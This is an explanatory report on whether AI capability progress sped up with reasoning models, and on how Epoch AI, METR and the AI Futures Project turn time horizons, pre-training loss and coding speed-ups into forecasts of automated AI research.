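Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested in April 2026 whether progress had really sped up, and whether reasoning models explained it. It used four measures:

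- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

For the mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated each model's ability from which questions it answered correctly, with the formula

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

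Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, *t* is time in years and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
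|---|---|---|
| Linear | *a* + *bt* | constant progress |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a jump, a new rate, or both |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a break between them | a change of rate at some date |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | acceleration set by *p* |
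| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | compounding acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | infinite ability at a finite date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it left out individual observations. The broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only record-setting models and using only the main numbered releases.

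Progress since 2023 on ECI, time horizon and mathematics clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Across these three measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

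This is good evidence of a speed-up in programming and mathematics, but weaker evidence about its cause. Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, since everyone knew by 2026 that reasoning models had been important. And within a few months, developers had started doing more reinforcement learning, having models write out their reasoning, and letting them use more compute per task. Epoch AI's method cannot separate the effects of these changes.

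### Whether the break came before o1

The timing is another reason for doubt. A LessWrong user fitted two joined lines to METR's record-setting models and found that the faster line began in early 2024, several months before o1-preview was released. The user repeated the fit thousands of times with a fifth of the models left out, and the break came before mid-May 2024 in 95% of the fits. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June without o1-style reasoning training, was already on the faster line.

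However, joined lines can put a break too early. Suppose the doubling time fell from seven months to four in September 2024, and o1 also brought a sudden jump of half a doubling. Joined lines cannot show a jump, so they have to meet earlier to account for it. The faster line gains 0.107 doublings a month on the slower one (1/4 − 1/7), so a jump of half a doubling moves the meeting point back almost five months, to April. Epoch AI's reasoning split doesn't have this problem, because its two lines need not meet.

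This does not explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some LessWrong users suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, without teaching the model to write long chains of thought. Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest that better pre-training also helped.

These figures are for pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It can therefore help separate the effects of pre-training from those of reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along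 with scores on Anthropic's internal version of ECI.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so the losses are comparable only within each company. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four months, almost as much as it had fallen in the previous eleven months. This drop alone could have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of the time-horizon trend.

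For OpenAI's models, the table is the strongest evidence that reasoning training and longer thinking caused the speed-up. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss. GPT-4.5, which had much more pre-training, scored 5.5 points lower than o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, shows a similar gain over its predecessors with no change in loss.

The companies sped up at different times, though. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that the 2024 break in ECI was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reasoning training had the same effect at both companies, but later at Anthropic.

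EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR instead thinks AI assistance with research probably drove much of Anthropic's acceleration, but cited no decisive evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this explanation well. The cause matters for forecasts because a delayed gain from reasoning training would run out eventually, whereas help from AI could grow as AI improves.

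### Whether the gain was temporary

If the speed-up came from enlarging a stage of training that once used very little compute, it should fade when that stage takes up a large share of the compute. The stage had already reached a large share at xAI by mid-2025. Progress would then return to its old rate, but time horizons would stay above the old trend line.

If the doubling time falls from seven months to four for two years and then goes back to seven, the horizon doubles 6 times in those two years instead of 3.4 times. The extra 2.6 doublings would have taken 18 months on the old trend, so every later milestone arrives 18 months earlier. Some forum users expected this permanent lead to be less than a year. If a forecaster instead assumes that the four-month doubling lasts another five years, the forecast horizon at the end is more than 80 times longer than with seven-month doublings.

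The speed-up showed no sign of fading by March 2026. The best ECI score recorded by Epoch AI rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 150.0 for GPT-5 in August, a rate of 9.5 points a year. It then rose to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro the following March, a rate of about 15 points a year. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the difference between these two rates could be noise, but a return to the rate before the speed-up looks unlikely. However, this does not show that reasoning training kept delivering gains at the same rate, because pre-training had started to improve again.

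### The faster fall in pre-training loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits the data with two lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the acceleration is roughly 4 to 10 times.

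Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. By November 2026 the loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Forecasters can therefore credit reasoning training with much of OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and 2025, but not with all of its progress in 2026.

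There are several reasons not to extend the new line very far. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small, and Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it was but thinks it possible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which could distort comparisons across that change.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast decline would end once OpenAI had used up that backlog of research.

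Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled, a much smaller increase than OpenAI's sevenfold one. Its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and then to 0.225 by November for an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year. The comparison is rough because it mixes released and unreleased models, but it fits the idea that much, but not all, of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up.

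Progress on tests also did not speed up as much as progress on loss. 机器之心 reports that METR found no similar acceleration in ECI, so a forecaster cannot assume that seven times the improvement in loss brings seven times the improvement in ability.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much open-weight reasoning models progress without any improvement in pre-training loss. ECI scores at a fixed pre-training loss rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half of recent progress came from outside pre-training. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

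### From a horizon to a compute requirement

To turn the trend into a training requirement, a forecaster chooses a horizon long enough to count as automated research and estimates how the horizon grows with training compute. On a chart with both axes logarithmic, the calculation is

extra orders of magnitude = log₁₀(target horizon / present horizon) / slope

One LessWrong user combined METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found that models with ten times the compute could do tasks about five times as long. On a log-log plot, that is a slope of log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7. At that rate, a horizon 100 times longer, roughly from an hour and a half to a month of work, would take 2 / 0.7, or about 2.9, more orders of magnitude of training compute.

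This slope overstates the effect of compute, because newer models also had better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to remove the effect of algorithms. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family were trained in nearly the same way but with different amounts of compute. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other tests. They measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does.

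The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. Once each combination of model family and test had its own starting level, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizon. This rose to 95% after a correction for the larger Llama models, which were trained on little text for their size. The line flattens somewhat at the top, so later increases in compute may lengthen the horizon less.

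| Basis of the slope | Longer horizon from 10x compute | Compute for a 100-fold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All models with compute estimates | 5x | 2.9 orders of magnitude |
| GPT models only, four data points | 3.2x | 3.9 orders of magnitude |
| Within families (Whitfill and colleagues) | 2.8x | 4.4 orders of magnitude |

The last row is in effective compute, which better algorithms also increase, while the first two rows are in actual FLOP. The last row therefore does not imply a later date than the first. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and takes 3.8 years to rise by 4.4 orders of magnitude. Actual FLOP, growing fourfold a year, takes 4.8 years to rise by 2.9 orders of magnitude.

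The paper's main forecast covers the case in which companies cannot keep increasing compute so quickly. It assumes that algorithms improve because researchers have more compute for experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Including the growth of research staff makes the slowdown only slightly smaller, at about 45%. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, AI reaches month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the slope also flattens as compute grows, even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

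These forecasts leave out the possibility that AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, which many people expect automated research to do. They are also based on models without reasoning training. Whitfill and colleagues treat any gain from that training as better algorithms, and their estimate of 3.5-fold a year is very uncertain, ranging from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Another LessWrong user estimated that month-long tasks would require about 3.5 orders of magnitude more effective training compute than o3. At tenfold growth a year, models would reach that level in early 2029. This estimate lies between the first and last rows of the table. But Epoch AI had no compute figures for OpenAI's reasoning models, so the user asked o3 to guess their effective compute, and warned that the exercise "doesn't really make sense". The user who made the fivefold estimate also stopped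 considering it relevant, because horizons had been growing faster since reasoning models appeared and there was no reliable data on how much compute those models had used.

The faster trend makes the problem worse. With doublings every 131 days, a 100-fold longer horizon takes 2.4 years, compared with 3.9 years at seven-month doublings. Two explanations are possible. If the slope is still 0.454, effective compute must be growing about 70-fold a year, and the requirement stays 4.4 orders of magnitude away. If effective compute is still growing 14-fold a year, the slope must have risen to 0.73, and the requirement is only 2.7 orders away. Both give the same date, and the horizon data alone cannot show which is right. The horizon trend is therefore a good reason to forecast an earlier date but a much weaker reason to lower the estimated training requirement.

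The method also counts only training compute, and Whitfill and colleagues leave inference out of their totals. But METR checks that agents have enough tokens to do their best, so its time horizons include the benefit of long reasoning. If a horizon grew only because a model reasoned for longer, the gain would look like an improvement in algorithms.

Estimates of the required compute in actual FLOP have also become harder to defend. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest training runs of early 2025 had used more than that. Kaplan attributes this to algorithms improving so quickly that total training compute is a much weaker guide to a model's ability than its pre-training loss.

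In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project considers it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. If so, the remaining compute would be needed for reinforcement learning and experiments, and the slope from Llama and Qwen would be little help in estimating how much.

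## AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The group made its first forecast in April 2025, seven months after o1 appeared, and had published four major revisions by November 2026. The largest revision moved the forecast date later, and reasoning models had little to do with that change.

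### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which an AI company automates its coding and then builds superintelligence during 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were somewhat later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028.

The group also published a forecast for the superhuman coder, the more demanding forerunner of the Automated Coder. One version extended METR's time-horizon trend, giving weight to the four-month doubling time seen in 2024 and 2025. It assumed that later doublings would take less effective compute than earlier ones, and that progress would speed up as AI took over part of the research. With median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. If every doubling took the same amount of effective compute,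 the predicted date was September 2028.

Reasoning models affected this forecast only through the faster doubling time, because it had no separate term for reasoning training or longer thinking. It also based software progress on researchers' labour and left out the chips they need for experiments. Lifland suspected that the model had flaws nobody had found yet, so his own median was 2030.

### How the AI Futures Model sets a requirement

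At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these forecasts with the AI Futures Model. The new model measures ability mainly by effective compute (*E*), which is training compute (*C*) multiplied by software efficiency (*S*), with present-day methods as the baseline.

To find the *E* that an Automated Coder needs, a forecaster first chooses the time horizon such a system would have. The model then estimates how much effective compute grew while horizons were growing, which turns a trend over time into a trend over effective compute. The forecaster extends that trend to the chosen horizon. If every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute, the calculation is

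orders of magnitude to go = doublings to go × years per doubling × orders of magnitude gained per year

The table shows the remaining requirement for several targets, assuming that the best AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings to go | Orders of magnitude to go, 5.5-month doublings | Orders of magnitude to go, 4-month doublings |
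|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 working year | 11.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 working years | 12.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 working years | 17.6 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Kokotajlo himself asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether an Automated Coder needs 100 years.

The last column assumes that horizon growth sped up while effective compute kept growing at its old rate. If reasoning training sped up the growth of both, the compute requirement should stay the same. Horizon data alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

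The group's preferred version also makes each doubling easier than the last. It reasons that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some finite level of effective compute. If each doubling takes a fraction *q* of the orders of magnitude that the previous one took, then

orders of magnitude for all doublings = orders of magnitude for the first / (1 − *q*)

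With four-month doublings, the first doubling takes 0.36 orders of magnitude. If each later doubling takes 0.9 times as much as the one before (*q* = 0.9), a horizon of one working year is 2.5 orders of magnitude away, 100 years is 3.0 away, and an infinite horizon is 3.6 away. If all doublings take the same amount, one year is 3.9 away and 100 years is 6.3 away. The choice of target therefore matters much less when *q* is 0.9, but the choice of *q* matters a great deal. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing *q* alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

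The rest of the model determines how quickly effective compute reaches the requirement. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as *E* grows. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. The product of the two is research effort, *R*, which improves software at the rate

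d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1−*β*)

where *β* sets how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. Better software raises *E*, which automates more of the work. In most of the group's simulations, software contributes more of the progress than training compute does.

### Thinking time in the model

Test-time compute is not a separate input. The model gives fixed shares of a company's chips to training, experiments and AI coders. Each coding task has a threshold of effective compute, *E*ᵢ, and below it AI contributes nothing to the task, however many chips the company uses. Above it, the work that AI does per unit of running compute grows as

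*η* = *η*₀ × (*E* / *E*ᵢ)^*k*

If *k* is 1, an AI with ten times the threshold does ten times as much work per unit of running compute as one that has just reached it. In GATE, by contrast, a model with too little training can do a task by thinking up to 100,000 times longer. A hard threshold fits Lifland's view that no practical amount of thinking lets a weaker model do the longest tasks, but it would overstate the requirement for coding work where many low-compute attempts and an automatic test are enough.

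Longer thinking still affects the forecast indirectly, because METR's horizons include its benefit. But an Automated Coder must do all the coding while running on at most 5% of the chips. If horizons grow partly because agents use more compute per task, the extrapolated horizon could reach its target before the system can meet that limit. The forecast date would then be too early, even if the estimate of training compute was right.

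### Why the date moved five years

With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the version of the old model in which each doubling is easier than the last. The AI Futures Project attributed the difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
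| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to software progress | 1 year |

Reasoning models are not on the list. New evidence about time horizons, which includes their results, had a small effect, adding about 0.6 years to the delay because horizons at 80% reliability grew more slowly than the group had predicted. The calculation left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% reliability.

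The two-year delay came partly from a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. That is true only if *β* is zero in the equation above. If *β* is 0.5 and research effort doubles once, software improves twice as fast at first, but slows to its original rate of improvement by the time it is four times as efficient.

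The old model had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder arrived. It assumed that if a superhuman coder made research nine times faster, an AI halfway there in orders of magnitude would already have made it three times faster. The group came to think that most of the speedup arrives later. About half of this correction came from fixing a programming error and the rest from choosing a more pessimistic curve.

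Two of the five years concern compute, but neither changes how much training an Automated Coder needs. Slower growth in chips means a company reaches that amount of training later, and a shortage of chips for experiments slows software progress. The group said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

### Kokotajlo's reading of the speed-up

Kokotajlo considered two explanations for the faster growth of time horizons since 2024. Each doubling might be easier than the last, which would lead to runaway growth, or companies might have gained a temporary boost from scaling up reinforcement learning. He leaned towards the second explanation because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and there is no theoretical reason to expect runaway growth on those. Companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so fast once it made up most of their training compute.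 He therefore expected progress to start slowing towards its long-run rate around the end of 2025, and thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not.

Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder is 2034 if the trend is a plain exponential and his other settings are unchanged, five years later than if each doubling is easier than the last. If the exponential trend keeps the four-month doubling time of the reinforcement-learning era, the forecast is 2030. Whether the fast trend lasts therefore shifts the forecast by about four years, compared with roughly one year for a single tenfold gain in effective compute. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the other settings should stay the same, since a forecaster who changes the slope may also have to change the horizon that counts as full automation.

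The slowdown did not appear when predicted, which weakens the case for planning on a quick return to the old trend. Kokotajlo may still have been right about 2024, since the renewed improvement in pre-training may have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

### The updates of April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

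Kokotajlo's last two changes shorten the target from three years to one and the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. In the simplified calculation above, they reduce the remaining distance from 6.2 orders of magnitude to 3.9. Most of that reduction comes from the faster doubling, so it depends on the assumption that growth in effective compute didn't speed up along with growth in horizons. The shorter target reflects his judgement about what coding requires, and Lifland did not make the same change. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo thinks the system only has to handle tasks long enough that it then improves faster than its work gets longer.

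Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. They still expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would lower the pace unless AI's help with research made up for it.

By August the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed strongly about how much easier each doubling gets, which can lead to very different dates. The group added two other ways to set the effective compute requirement, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coders at the leading companies.

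Their preferred method uses the coding speed-up, *U*. A value of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate *U* − 1:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((*U* at the target − 1) / (*U* now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR found a speed-up as low as 1.04 in an experiment, though it thought this figure was biased downward. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to spring 2030.

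The full model estimates the compute requirement from how much AI speeds up coding, rather than from the time horizon. It adjusts its assumptions about how coding tasks become automatable until the present speed-up and its growth match the forecaster's estimates. It then finds the effective compute at which AI coders alone would be worth more than human coders alone.

The revenue method instead relates the leading company's annual revenue to its score on Epoch AI's ECI. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point increase in that score. Forecasters guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then use this relationship to estimate the score an Automated Coder would need.

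All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because the same people chose the settings for each method and, as they acknowledged, might have favoured their existing views without noticing.

The AI Futures Project also switched its website's default measure from effective compute to ECI. It explained that effective compute already depends on a measure of ability, because software efficiency is the training compute saved at equal ability. It added that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability had become "increasingly fraught". The model still uses effective compute internally and converts each order of magnitude into a fixed number of ECI points, with the best AI of August 2026 at 161 and progress at 15 points a year. Reasoning training can therefore raise a model's effective compute,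 but the conversion doesn't distinguish between points gained from pre-training, reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

Another change in August added a delay between finding a better algorithm and benefiting from it. In the earlier version, software improvements took effect at once. The new one simulates the training run a company needs to turn a better algorithm into a better model, which makes very fast progress after full automation less likely.

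### The November update and its critics

METR's investigation of Anthropic led to a much larger revision in November 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They improved by about 29 points a year on an internal index, compared with 15 earlier. METR did not think a change in the growth of training compute could explain the speedup. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but called that guess very uncertain.

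Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

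| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's reported levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

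The first method keeps the model's equations and the ranges of its settings but discards simulations that don't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations usually have AI with better research taste. In the median one, AI already matched a median human researcher in September 2026. The filter therefore favours cases in which relatively little effective compute is left to gain, but it does not measure how much. When the group also required a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because this required AI's contribution to have grown more slowly.

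Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration of AI research compounds. She used the speed of current progress for this argument, whereas her 2020 report based its forecast on the training compute a brain-like network would need.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had ruled out training compute, but not experiment compute, as a major cause of the acceleration. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. If Anthropic doubled its experiment compute in this way, everything else would account for a factor of about 1.5 in a 1.9-fold acceleration. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute very likely grew faster than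 usual, because more productive researchers can make better use of extra chips.

The implied effect on researchers also seemed too large to Tadepalli. To explain most of the acceleration, AI would have to make each researcher about seven times as fast. If a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, that is worth 49 times as many people, and Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar choice, and the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only 1.3 times per researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress. The two companies may differ, and OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with an older model rather than with no AI. But the gap between 7 and 1.3 is wide enough to make METR's 80%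 a weak basis for forecasting a date.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who created the Full Takeoff Model, updated strongly towards earlier automation. However, he attributed some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models, because it made a given amount of research effort produce more progress. This explanation matters more to forecasters who attribute less of the speed-up to AI's labour. Davidson also thinks a shortage of compute could still slow research later, particularly if some better algorithms work only in larger training runs.

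Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed development. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical of the whole approach. He compared forecasts with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the time horizons estimated from ECI were 33 times as long as those recorded at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

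If real horizons are shorter by a constant factor of 33, reaching a given horizon on real work takes five more doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. But the horizon required for an Automated Coder on METR's tasks already allows for some difference between tests and real work, so adding the full 20 months could count that difference twice. The gap between test and real horizons is a weaker objection to forecasts based on how much actual coders speed up, which don't use time horizons.

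### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, has eight. Kwa left out time horizons because he considered them too poorly defined to settle how fast later doublings come. He also combined coding and research taste into one set of research tasks. His equations are

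d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1−*β*)

*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*(ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*ₕ)))

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, *S* is software efficiency and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labour and compute add to research output, and *β* again sets how quickly improvements get harder. *E*ₕ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how fast the share rises after that.

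The first equation divides labour by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of tasks that AI can do, because people work only on the remaining tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The model assumes that *f* never quite reaches 100%, so some human work always remains to slow research. Kwa chose this assumption, and a trend in which doublings do not get easier, to keep the forecast conservative.

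Kwa's assumptions imply a range for *E*ₕ relative to existing AI, though he gives no figure in FLOP. He assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. If it could do 50%, the best AI of that month was already at *E*ₕ. If it could do only 25%, *E*ₕ was higher by a factor of 3^(1/*v*). Kwa puts 1/*v*, which he calls slowness, between 1.5 and 4.2, so this factor is between 5 and 100. If the best AI of January 2026 counts as 10²⁶ FLOP, automating half of AI research takes between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ effective FLOP.

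Automating more than half of tasks takes much more effective compute. When effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/*v*), the share of automated tasks rises from 50% to 73%. With a slowness of 3.6, that factor is e^3.6, or about 37. Another 37-fold increase raises the share to 88%, and a third raises it to 95%. For early 2026, Kwa assumes annual growth of 5-fold for software and 2.6-fold for compute. The next table uses their product, 13-fold annual growth in effective compute.

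| Slowness (1/*v*) | Effective compute from 50% to 73% | Effective compute from 50% to 99% | Time from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5x | 1,000x | 2.7 years |
| 2.85 (middle of the range) | 17x | 490,000x | 5.1 years |
| 3.6 | 37x | 15 million x | 6.4 years |
| 4.2 | 67x | 240 million x | 7.5 years |

With middle values for both slowness and the starting share, 99% automation requires about 2 million times the effective compute of the best AI of January 2026. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a developer would reach that level in 5.7 years, by September 2031. Kwa's simulations give a median of late 2032, though one passage in his note says mid-2032. In the simulations, compute grows more slowly after 2029 and software gets harder to improve, but automation offsets part of the slowdown. The forecast is most sensitive to slowness and *β*. The median stays before 2036 unless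 slowness is above 3.6, and a *β* of 0.9 moves it to 2034.

Reasoning models affect this forecast only through the estimate that software efficiency grows fivefold a year. If a one-off gain from reasoning training inflated that estimate, the dates are too early. Using Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold growth instead would add about 11 months to the calculation above.

Kwa also assumes that training and running AI become more efficient at the same rate. That suits a technique that gives the same ability with a smaller model, but reasoning training increased the compute used per answer. The full gain that Epoch AI measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came with 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. Counting such a gain as ordinary software efficiency implies that AI workers take less compute to run, when they actually take more. This doesn't change the dates in Kwa's model, because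 it assumes that there are always enough AI workers and that only human labour causes delays. If running compute were scarce, 99% of tasks could be automatable well before a company had enough compute to automate them.

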